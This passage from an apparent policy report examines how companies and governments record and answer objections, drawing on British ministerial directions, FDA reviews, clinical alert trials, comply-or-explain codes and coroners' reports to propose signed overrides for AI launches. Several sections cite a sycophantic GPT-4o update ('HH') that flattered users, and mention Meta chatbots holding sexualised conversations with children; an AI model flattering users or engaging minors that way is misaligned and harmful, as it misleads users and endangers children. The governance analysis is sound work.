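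A signed override would have settled whether Zuckerberg had made the decision on parental controls. In a large company, a manager can end an argument by claiming that the chief executive has already decided, which is awkward for a junior employee to check. If the safety staff had been entitled to see a signed rationale, they could have found out. It would also have helped Zuckerberg if the managers had misreported him or if he had good reasons that nobody wrote down.

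The trial left this question open. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before the chatbots came out, and its case was mainly about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe those platforms were for young users. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. He also ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children in the state. Meta said it would appeal. The much larger judgment described in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) concerns Facebook privacy.

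### British officials ask for the order in writing

The British government has a standing procedure for overrides of this kind. The most senior official in each department, usually called the permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires this spending to be within the department's legal powers and budget, meet the standards of public conduct, give good value and be feasible.

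If a minister's plan fails one of these standards, the official should first try to change it. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written order, known as a ministerial direction, and specify which standard the plan fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the official must carry it out without further delay, and responsibility for the decision passes to the minister.

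The official then promptly sends the request and the direction to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, to the committee that oversees the department, and to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The department also publishes both documents unless the public interest requires secrecy, and even then the committees and the auditor get their copies. Sending copies to overseers even when the documents are secret is probably the best part of the system for an AI developer to copy. A company could keep an override secret from competitors and still send it to its board's safety committee on the same day.

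A direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official in charge of overseas aid, objected to paying for the Pergau Dam in Malaysia. Ministers directed him to pay, and the High Court ruled in 1994 that the aid was unlawful. An official who receives a direction has to ask the minister to reconsider it at suitable stages, or if circumstances change significantly. An override for an AI model could similarly lapse when the company adds a feature or opens the model to a new group of users.

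Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, mostly because of doubts about value for money. The sums ranged from £500 for travel to tens of billions of pounds in the financial crisis and the pandemic. The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, has none for 2011 to 2014. The Institute for Government found 19 in 2020 alone, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Many of the 2020 directions concerned emergency pandemic support, which officials had little time to assess for value for money. A sudden rise in overrides at an AI company could likewise mean that it was in a genuine hurry or that executives had stopped taking objections seriously, and someone would have to read the documents to find out which.

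Some of the officials' doubts look justified in hindsight. Prospect's *No minister* lists Kids Company, a charity, and London's Garden Bridge, which was never built, as notoriously wasteful projects that went ahead by direction. But famous failures, like HH, can't show how often the doubters are right.

The number of directions probably understates the procedure's effect. The Institute for Government notes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them of a problem, and some former officials have found that just threatening to ask for a direction makes people think harder. But officials sometimes stay silent. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that nobody had requested a direction for several projects with serious risks to value for money, including a failed reorganisation of fire service control rooms. Some officials feared that asking would look like a breakdown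 in their relationship with the minister or an attempt to block the policy. Outsiders also can't count all the cases. In a written answer, *Ministerial Powers*, the Treasury minister Murray (2026) declined to tell Parliament whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024.

Under HM Treasury's rules, ministers have to do less than officials, because they don't have to answer the objection point by point. In practice they may do more. In February 2026 Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, asked the prime minister for a direction on the terms under which the head of the civil service was leaving. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary* (2026) contains her request and the prime minister's reply, each with its author's reasons. A similar pair of short letters would suit an AI launch well, because the objector and the decision-maker each write one.

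### An FDA director overrules his reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also publishes disagreements about the products it approves. A 2007 law requires the documents it releases with a new drug's approval to include a summary that notes disputes within the review team and explains how officials resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with that summary must write a separate review, and managers may not alter a reviewer's report once it is final. The law therefore protects the objectors' own words, a protection Thiokol's engineers lacked.

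Two such disputes concerned Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In 2023 FDA reviewers were not convinced that it worked, but Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled them and approved it for children aged four and five. He granted an accelerated approval, which relies on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case how much of a shortened muscle protein the patients produced. Sarepta had to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

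That trial, in 125 boys aged four to seven, missed its main goal. After a year, the treated boys scored 0.65 points better than the others on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers opposed a wider approval. Marks overruled them again in June 2024, pointing to secondary measures such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. He extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, although the approval for that group was still an accelerated one.

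In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients in June and, at the FDA's request, paused all US shipments for about a week in July. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who can't walk and added a liver damage warning of its most prominent kind. Marks had left the agency in the spring after a dispute over vaccines.

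The deaths alone don't prove that the reviewers were right and Marks was wrong, just as Discovery's safe return didn't vindicate Griffin. The reviewers mainly objected that the benefit was unproven, not that the treatment would kill people, and the disease is fatal without treatment. But a serious risk is harder to justify when the evidence of a benefit is weak, and the evidence was weakest for the patients who could no longer walk. Because the FDA published both sides' reasoning, outsiders can judge Marks's decision on what he knew in 2024.

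The case also shows a weakness in conditions for reversal. Marks's first approval was conditional on a further trial, which missed its main goal. He then decided that the results as a whole were good enough and widened the approval. He may have had sound medical reasons, but he was judging his own earlier decision. When an AI executive signs an override and promises to withdraw the model under certain conditions, someone else should decide whether those conditions have been met.

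### Would people stop writing things down?

A company's lawyers may well dislike signed overrides. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, and a signed statement that an executive knew about a danger and accepted it would greatly help an injured user's case. Proof that the company knew can also increase the damages. Executives who expect this may decide by phone, or write something too bland to be useful. They may also discourage staff from putting objections in writing, which would be worse, because the company would then lose the warnings as well as the reasons for overriding them.

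Sending a written override through a lawyer wouldn't reliably keep it out of court. American courts protect communications made to get legal advice, but an override records a business decision.

Meta's experience partly supports this worry, since its safety staff wrote frank messages and New Mexico used them against the company. But Zuckerberg was still named in the case, even though the filings contained nothing he had written. The state described his role through his subordinates' messages, and Meta's spokesman had to defend him with the same second-hand accounts. Staff at AI developers also discuss products in chat channels all day, as they did with HH, so a company that abolished formal overrides would still leave plenty of evidence that it knew about a problem and would mainly lose the evidence of why it went ahead.

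Poritz (2026), in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, reports that the state also accused Meta of misrepresenting how safe its platforms were while knowing that youth safety was not its priority. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards. The jury sided with the state. A company that tells users about the risks it has accepted is less exposed to a claim of misrepresentation, but it could still face a claim that the product itself did harm.

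Records can also protect the people who write them. HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023) advises officials that a written assessment of a project helps them deal with later challenges, for instance from the Public Accounts Committee. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants a direction as protection when appearing before a committee of MPs. Similarly, a written override would give an AI executive evidence to show a court if they had listened to the objection, ordered a test and set a condition for withdrawal, but not if they had dismissed the objection in five minutes.

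The protection is less certain for a company than for a government. Ministers and NASA's leaders mostly answer to committees and inquiries and rarely risk paying damages. A company may have to defend an override before a jury, which reads it after someone has been hurt, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time of signing. Some careful executives will therefore lose cases they might have won without the document.

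The British approach to publication might reduce the downside of a written override. Officials write a full and frank assessment of each major project but normally publish only a summary, and freedom of information law has exemptions that protect candid advice. A company can't withhold the full version from a court in the same way. But it can keep the document short and factual, and write one only when an objection is serious enough to justify a senior person's time. Those limits seem to strengthen the case for writing things down, because the most damaging evidence will often exist anyway.

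Executives will still be tempted to leave no record, especially when their reasons are weak. In the British system, the official who has to spend the money remains responsible until the minister signs, so the official has a reason to insist on the document. An AI developer could similarly let whoever carries out the release refuse to deploy a model with an unresolved objection until an executive signs an override.

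## Does having to give reasons change decisions?

An executive who must explain an override in writing may realise that the reasons are weak and call off the launch, or may simply write the best defence they can of a decision they have already made. Much of the controlled evidence on whether giving reasons changes decisions comes from medicine, where researchers can require some clinicians to justify their prescriptions and compare what they prescribe with what other clinicians do.

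### Justifying an antibiotic

Antibiotics don't work against colds or flu, and guidelines advise against them for acute bronchitis, but many patients get them anyway. Between 2011 and 2014 a research team tested three ways to reduce this prescribing in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the one most like a reasoned override. When clinicians ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, they saw an alert with a short summary of the guideline and a box for typing their reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The text would appear in the patient's record, where other clinicians would see it. If the box stayed empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't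 have to write anything.

In the second remedy, clinicians saw a list of other treatments. In the third, they received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best tenth of their peers, and most learned from the subject line that they were not top performers. The team randomly assigned each practice to some combination of the three remedies, or to none, for 18 months. All 248 clinicians, including those in the control practices, received some education on the guidelines.

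The table gives the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. The last column covers the year after the team switched the remedies off, and its starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.

| | Start of trial | After 18 months | Fall beyond the control group's | Year after the remedies ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% to 11.8% |
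| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 7.4% to 8.8% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 4.8% to 6.3% |

Having to write a justification clearly reduced prescribing, but by much less than a before-and-after comparison suggests. Prescribing fell by 18 points in the group that had to write justifications and by 11 in the control group, whose members had also volunteered for a study of their prescribing. A company that introduced signed overrides and then saw executives become more cautious could easily overestimate the new rule's effect.

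An earlier pilot supports the same point. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) tested the three remedies on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, but it fell no further among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions than among the rest. The pilot was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

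The benefit of written justification also faded once the prompts stopped. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that after a year the justification group no longer differed from the control group, while the peer comparison group still prescribed less. According to Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers think peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, whereas justification relied on the prompt. The fading matters less for a company, which would keep its rule in place, but it suggests that writing ten overrides won't necessarily make an executive a better judge of objections.

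### Was it the reason or the alert?

Clinicians in the antibiotic trial's control practices saw no alert, so the trial can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of the alert. The researchers expected the prompt to work by reminding clinicians of the guideline, putting their reputation among colleagues at stake, and making it easier not to prescribe, since that required no typing. A prompt that worked mainly by being a nuisance would still reduce prescribing, but without making clinicians think harder about the decision.

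Two other trials come closer to isolating the effect of having to give a reason, because in each, both groups saw an alert and only one had to respond to it. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. Clinicians who ordered an opioid saw a guideline, and some also had to write a justification. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a prescription were 26% lower when clinicians had to justify it, but the uncertainty ranged from 54% lower to 18% higher.

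The other trial took place in hospitals and involved warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to a standard alert or to one that required a response. According to the trial's registration entry, Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, that response was a specific "reason for override". Clinicians dropped the risky order after 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of those that didn't, so requiring a reason had no measurable effect.

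These results leave open the possibility that requiring reasons helps. The opioid trial had little room for improvement, because clinicians prescribed opioids to only about 3% of the patients. Its version of the prompt was also weaker, because the health systems' governance groups had asked the researchers not to put a note in the record when a clinician left the box empty. Clinicians therefore faced no penalty for giving no reason. Still, the two trials that best isolate the effect of giving a reason found no clear benefit, and the successful antibiotic prompt combined the request for a reason with a reminder, an audience and some extra work.

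A larger trial with the full combination did succeed. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts against education alone among 371 clinicians at 60 practices. The alerts warned of harms, and some told clinicians what most of their colleagues did. For two kinds of unnecessary test, clinicians who ordered the test anyway also had to record a justification that others could see. Over 18 months, prostate cancer tests in men over 75 fell by 8.7 per 100 patients relative to the control group, and urine tests without a stated medical reason fell by 5.5. The alert about overtreating diabetes did not require a justification, and overtreatment fell by only 1.4 per 100.

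The justification may not explain that difference, because a doctor may find it harder to cut back a patient's existing medicine than to skip a test. The size of the fall in urine tests is also uncertain, because some clinicians may have ordered the same test and just recorded a better reason for it. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the alerts ended, prostate testing rose again while urine testing stayed lower.

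Requiring reasons could also improve the paperwork for launches without improving the decisions. A product team that dislikes writing overrides could classify a new model as a minor update, or persuade a tester to file a comment instead of an objection. The antibiotic pilot checked whether clinicians had changed their diagnoses to avoid the prompt and found no sign of it. A company could make a similar check by having someone outside the product team review a sample of the launches that went ahead without a recorded objection.

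### What people write when they override an alert

Hospitals have many written reasons for overrides because their prescribing software often prompts users for one. Most of these reasons explain very little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of cases, nobody selected a reason. In another 43%, the user chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. Users typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were gibberish such as "Gjgfh".

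A tidier set of reasons can still hide bad decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care, of which reviewers judged 158, or 32%, inappropriate. Many of these drug combinations put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome. The most common reason, given for 44% of all the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". A busy clinician can select this responsible-sounding promise about the future in a second. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and explained what they meant only 18 times.

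About two thirds of the overrides were reasonable, though, so a high override rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Many of the alerts are probably not worth heeding. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision* (2008) says physicians ignore the vast majority of alerts because the alerts are clinically irrelevant. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that rising override rates have made people question whether such systems are appropriate.

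The number of alerts probably makes the written reasons worse, since nobody can write or read four million explanations. But neither study of written reasons varied the number of alerts, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from volume and how much from irrelevant alerts. Researchers are trying to make prompts rarer. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial, with prompts dating from 2026, that asks for a justification only when a clinician makes a risky opioid order for a patient already at elevated risk. The team behind the alerts for older patients also suggested showing them less often, to reduce fatigue.

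Making an override difficult changes behaviour much more than asking for a reason does. Penn Medicine describes a "nearly hard stop" that blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin together with a particular antibiotic unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately had to wait for it. The stop blocked urgent orders as well as careless ones, and a veto over launches would have the same defect if its holder could not tell which launches were sound.

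### When being answerable improves thinking

Psychologists have studied the more general question of how people's judgment changes when they expect to explain it to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. People become more self-critical mainly if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it, if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience will judge how they reached the decision and not just how it turned out.

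Philip Tetlock explains this by assuming that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply adopt that view. Otherwise they have to imagine objections from several sides, and may notice a real weakness while doing so. People who have already committed to a decision will put the effort into defending it. Extra accountability can then make matters worse, because people find it harder to abandon a decision once they have built an elaborate case for it.

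An executive explaining the decision to launch HH, the GPT-4o update that users liked and testers doubted, would naturally have cited the A/B test if writing to a boss who cared about how often users returned. An executive who didn't know the reader's priorities would have had more reason to ask what the test might have missed. If OpenAI had asked for the explanation the day after launch, it would probably have received a good summary of the favourable results.

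In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He said the helpful kind also requires an audience that the decision-maker respects. Hall (2015), reviewing later work, finds that accountability can reduce some biases and amplify others, and that researchers have linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. The National Academies discuss the same research in connection with intelligence failures such as the missing weapons in Iraq. They call accountability "no panacea" and want agencies to test any new form of it in controlled field trials before adopting it.

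Managers in the same organisation may also answer to different groups. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes how having to justify a decision can push people towards the style of reasoning their own group favours. In an advertising agency, researchers rely on numbers, while the creative department relies on empathy and personal judgment. AI developers have a similar divide between the people who run A/B tests and those who do vibe checks. If each side writes its reasons for its own manager, both may become more entrenched, which is an argument for giving both sets of reasons to the same reader.

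Later research, some of it by Tetlock and his colleagues, qualifies the advice to judge people on process. It finds that judging by process and judging by outcomes each have advantages, depending on the task and how long people have been doing it. Outcomes are a good standard for someone who makes hundreds of forecasts and soon learns which were right. They are a poor standard for launches, because a company makes few of them and a reckless launch can succeed. However, a board that judged only the process might reward executives for good paperwork even when their decisions were poor.

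### Getting the timing and the reader right

The decision-maker should write the rationale before deciding, but that is hard to arrange. In the opioid trial, clinicians went ahead with 88% of the prescriptions that triggered an alert, and Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had already decided before they entered the order. An executive is in much the same position when an objection arrives two days before a launch the company has planned for months.

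A company could therefore announce at the start of testing that any override will need a written rationale, and ask for part of it then. Before seeing the A/B results, the decision-maker would write down what kind of report from testers would be enough to delay the launch. An executive who had written "several experienced testers independently dislike the tone" would find it awkward to dismiss that report a week later. They could still do so, but would have to explain what had changed.

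The person who reads an executive's reasons for an override should not be an ally, or ideally a known opponent. If every override goes to the same sceptical safety manager, executives will learn which phrases satisfy that person, or decide that nothing will and stop trying. The company could instead keep a small panel of respected senior people with differing views, and pick a reader at random after the executive has finished writing. The reader would check whether the reasons answer the objection and could send them back once. This only works if the reader's career doesn't depend on the executive. Clinicians in the antibiotic trial wrote for colleagues whose good opinion they presumably wanted, but most of a chief executive's potential readers are subordinates, so a board member would probably have to review the chief executive's own overrides.

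Overrides also have to be rare enough for someone to read them properly. If 200 of the signals in a release like HH each required a five-minute explanation, the executive would spend about 17 hours writing and would soon be writing the equivalent of "physician approved override". It would be better to write one careful page on each of the two or three objections that staff could not resolve among themselves.

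AI makes empty reasons easier to produce and harder to spot. A language model can turn "users like it" into a page of balanced prose that looks far better than "Gjgfh" but may contain no more thought. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial had to type their own reasons, and that small effort may explain some of the prompt's effect. A company could let executives use a model to check facts or find gaps in their reasoning, but require them to write the central argument themselves and defend it to the reader in a short conversation. Executives who haven't thought about the objection will find it harder to fake the conversation than the document.

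### A launch is not a prescription

The medical trials measured success by whether clinicians followed a guideline. That made sense because the guidelines were well supported, and in the antibiotic trial the researchers suppressed the prompt for patients with conditions that might justify an exception. Nobody has a comparable guideline for whether to release a chatbot that its testers find slightly off. Without one, a company can't tell whether fewer overrides would be an improvement.

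Prescribing is also frequent and routine, so a prompt works partly by interrupting a habit. An executive deciding on a major launch is seldom acting out of habit and has usually heard the arguments already, so a request for reasons might have less effect than it did for antibiotics. It might also have a greater effect, because the executive can spend an hour on a launch, while a doctor has only a moment for each prescription.

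An AI developer would struggle to settle this by experimenting on its own launches. Suppose that objections change the plan 20% of the time when executives don't have to give reasons, and 40% of the time when they do. The company would need about 80 objections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual level of significance. At the NRC's rate of about ten objections a year, collecting all 160 would take about 16 years.

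The company could run a quicker test using old launches. It would give managers the evidence that was available before each one, including the testers' remarks, and ask whether they would launch. Half the managers would have to write their reasons for an unknown reader before answering. The managers should come from outside the original teams, since anyone who remembered HH would know how it ended. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether writing reasons makes people better at telling faulty launches from sound ones, or just more reluctant to launch anything.

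## What does a duty to answer every concern achieve?

A company can demand a written override for only a few objections, but a duty to answer also covers the many smaller concerns. A duty to acknowledge only requires the company to confirm that someone received the concern. A duty to reply with reasons requires it to tell the objector what it will do, or why it will do nothing. Comply or explain is stricter still, because the company must publish its reasons for refusing.

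A company can meet any of these duties without thinking about the concern. An automatic email counts as an acknowledgement. OpenAI could have replied to the testers of HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, by thanking them for their feedback and promising to monitor the model's tone. The same reply would fit any complaint about any model. Under comply or explain, an executive could have declared that HH already followed the Model Spec, and would then not have had to explain anything.

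The table lists six duties of this kind that are in use or have been.

| | When is the reply due? | What must it contain? | What can happen if it is missing or empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Corporate Governance Code | In each annual report | The reasons for any departure from the Code | Shareholders can object |
| Coroners in England and Wales | 56 days | Action taken or planned, or why there is none | The judiciary names those who don't reply |
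| Coroners in Victoria, Australia | Three months | What action, if any, the organisation has taken | The public can read an empty reply online |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 60 days | Whether Meta will follow the recommendation | The board can criticise Meta publicly |
| US State Department's Dissent Channel | Two working days to acknowledge, normally 30 to 60 to reply | A substantive response | No set consequence |
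| California's SB 53 | Every month | The state of the investigation and any action taken | The employee may have grounds to sue |

### Companies that neither comply nor explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets standards for the boards of listed companies, such as that the chair should be independent when first appointed. A company can depart from a provision if it explains why. This approach began with a 1992 code, and several other countries have copied it.

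Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked how 245 large non-financial companies dealt with eight provisions of an earlier version of the Code between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so the Code evidently changed what companies did. But companies explained most of their departures poorly. They gave no explanation for about two in ten, a general one for about six in ten, and company-specific reasons for only the remaining two or so.

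The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned circumstances that a reader could check, even if it wasn't convincing. Neither BBA nor Reuters had appointed a senior independent director. BBA passed by explaining that three directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle, but Reuters failed because it said only that the appointment was unnecessary at present.

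Most companies that didn't comply repeated the same explanation every year until they did. Arcot and colleagues conclude that shareholders cared whether a company complied but took little notice of its explanation if it didn't. Morrison, a supermarket chain, had departed from six of the eight provisions with poor explanations or none. Shareholders apparently did not object until 2004, when Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. By September 2005 it had appointed several non-executive directors, having previously had none.

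Investors could have learned from the explanations. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that didn't comply and gave general reasons or none. Adjusting for company size and for how the market valued each company's assets widened the gap to more than 12%. That larger figure is shaky, because the period was short and the adjustment left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The gap also doesn't show that writing a better explanation improves a company. Well-run companies probably had good reasons already and found them easy to state. If the same is true of AI developers, a board that can't judge a technical concern could still treat a reply without specific reasons as a warning about the team that wrote it.

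The newest figures come from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the Code. Its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that 39 of the 100 companies sampled departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. The two years are not strictly comparable, because this was the first review under a new version of the Code. Some companies explained clearly why they had departed, what the risks were and whether the arrangement was temporary, but the quality of explanations was inconsistent and still needs to improve. Companies also tended to report what their boards had discussed without explaining what changed as a result.

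More departures may even be a good sign. FRC (2026) warned in March that suspicion of departures was leading companies to declare full compliance when another arrangement would have served their shareholders better. FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance despite a clear departure they had not disclosed. It also gives examples of explanations the regulator considers vague. One company justified having a chair who was not independent by saying the other directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

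Under the guidance, companies should use plain language to give the background to a departure and a convincing reason for it, describe the risks and how they will limit them, and say whether and when they will comply. An AI developer could use the same checklist, with little change, for replies to its testers.

Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, argue that much of the Code is now irrelevant and that expectations about disclosure and compliance have escalated. They would abolish the Code, along with comply or explain.

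Comply or explain seems better suited to an AI developer's standing rules than to individual objections. Investors can compare explanations under the Code because every company faces the same provisions every year, whereas a tester's objection usually concerns one model and arises once. But a developer could adopt a standing rule that every launch needs an evaluation for each behaviour its own guidelines discourage. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain, before releasing HH, why it had no test for sycophancy. If product teams repeatedly departed from the rule without ever giving a good reason, the company could make it compulsory, as Arcot and colleagues suggest for the provisions with the worst explanations.

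### Coroners can demand a reply but not a good one

Coroners in England and Wales investigate unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds circumstances that could cause more deaths, they must report them to whoever may have the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to respond in writing, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) explains that the recipient must set out what it has done or will do, and when, or why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner can extend the deadline but has no power to chase a reply or punish a recipient who ignores the deadline.

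Estimates of how many recipients answer vary widely. The law firm Clyde & Co cites the Chief Coroner's figure that 16 of the 713 reports from 2024, about 2%, had a reply outstanding. The judiciary's list of missing replies includes 29 reports from that year, about 4%. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, looked at roughly 12 years of reports and found that 28% had received no response and another 14% only partial responses, according to a Times article that Patient Safety Learning (2025) reproduces in part.

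The different periods probably explain some of this. The judiciary only began publishing a list of organisations that failed to reply at the end of 2024, and older studies also found low response rates. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, National Health Service (NHS) bodies had answered 51% of the reports they received, government bodies 29% and professional bodies 19%. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths*, reviewed eight studies of reports on mental health and related subjects, and found response rates as low as 58% in some analyses. The official figures also look better over time because an organisation can come off the list once it has replied (Judiciary of England and Wales, *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report*, 2026). One that answers a year late may therefore no longer appear on it.

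Publicly naming organisations that fail to reply seems to have reduced the number of missing replies. The first list in Judiciary of England and Wales' *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) has 25 entries for replies due over nearly a year. The next three lists, each covering half a year, have 12, 9 and 3. The Ministry of Justice appears in seven of the first 25 entries and in none of the later ones. Removals can't easily explain the fall, because organisations have had the most time to get their names off the oldest list. An AI developer could easily do the same by showing all staff which teams have overdue replies.

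Publishing names doesn't stop organisations from replying on time but avoiding the question. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study by Baker and colleagues of 210 replies to coroners' reports on deaths linked to mental health. Some organisations sent generic text that ignored the coroner's concerns. Others cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation. A product team could avoid a tester's concern in the same ways, for example by citing a safety evaluation that doesn't measure what the tester noticed.

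Coroners can only respond to a poor answer by forwarding it to someone with more influence over the organisation that wrote it, such as its regulator. An objector at an AI developer could likewise have the right to send an inadequate reply to the next manager on the escalation ladder.

### Do the answers lead to action?

Georgia Richards, the epidemiologist who founded the Preventable Deaths Tracker, thinks very few coroners' reports have led to meaningful change, and that when one does, other pressures, such as media scrutiny or determined families, often deserve the credit. *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) allows a more exact estimate, from the Australian state of Victoria. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had to answer a coroner's recommendations within three months, and the court publishes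 the answers. These can be vague, so Sutherland and colleagues asked the organisations what they had actually done.

Ninety of the 153 organisations took part, and they had received 164 recommendations in total. They had carried out 37% because the coroner recommended it and rejected 27%. They had already carried out the other 36% for other reasons, often after investigating the death themselves. This is unsurprising because coroners made their recommendations almost three years after the death on average. The organisations reported on their own conduct, so the results may look better than they were.

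It's doubtful that the duty to answer increased the share of recommendations that organisations followed. A 2008 study, from before the rule, found that organisations in Victoria accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part, compared with 37% under the rule. The two studies used different methods, so they could have missed a modest improvement. For about half of the accepted recommendations, organisations rated the compulsory, published reply as an important reason for acting. But they rated preventing deaths as an important reason for 93%, so perhaps many would have acted anyway.

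A reply can be useful even when it is a refusal. Organisations that rejected a coroner's recommendation most often said it was impractical or irrelevant to their work, and a coroner who reads this can write a better recommendation next time. Only 59% of the organisations had been able to give the coroner information beforehand. An AI developer can avoid this problem by having the product team talk to the objector before anyone writes a formal reply. Some testers' concerns will turn out to be about something the team has already fixed.

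### Two months at Meta and the State Department

Meta's Oversight Board is an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta need not follow the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. By the board's count in 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the board had made since 2021.

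That is twice the rate in Victoria, but the board's figure includes unfinished work, and Meta can clarify a rule about posts more easily than a hospital can change how it treats patients. The board also follows up its recommendations for years and separates those Meta has shown it carried out from those it only reports carrying out, which no coroner can do. Having a permanent body that keeps asking for proof probably achieves more than the 60-day limit does.

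The board's influence also depends on what Meta chooses to bring to it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. Meta had to answer the board's recommendations but did not have to seek them before it acted. Similarly, a developer could fulfil a duty to answer every recorded concern and still launch before testers had a chance to record any.

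The US State Department's Dissent Channel is closer to what a tester would use, because it carries objections from staff to the leaders they work for. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to a policy without going through their own superiors. Under the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook, the Secretary of State's policy planning staff acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual also forbids reprisals.

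Nobody outside the department can measure how often these messages change a policy, because the department keeps them confidential and the public mostly hears about the ones that leak. In one leaked message, from 2016, 51 officials urged military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In another, from 2017, about 1,000 officials objected to President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, and his press secretary said they could get with the programme or leave.

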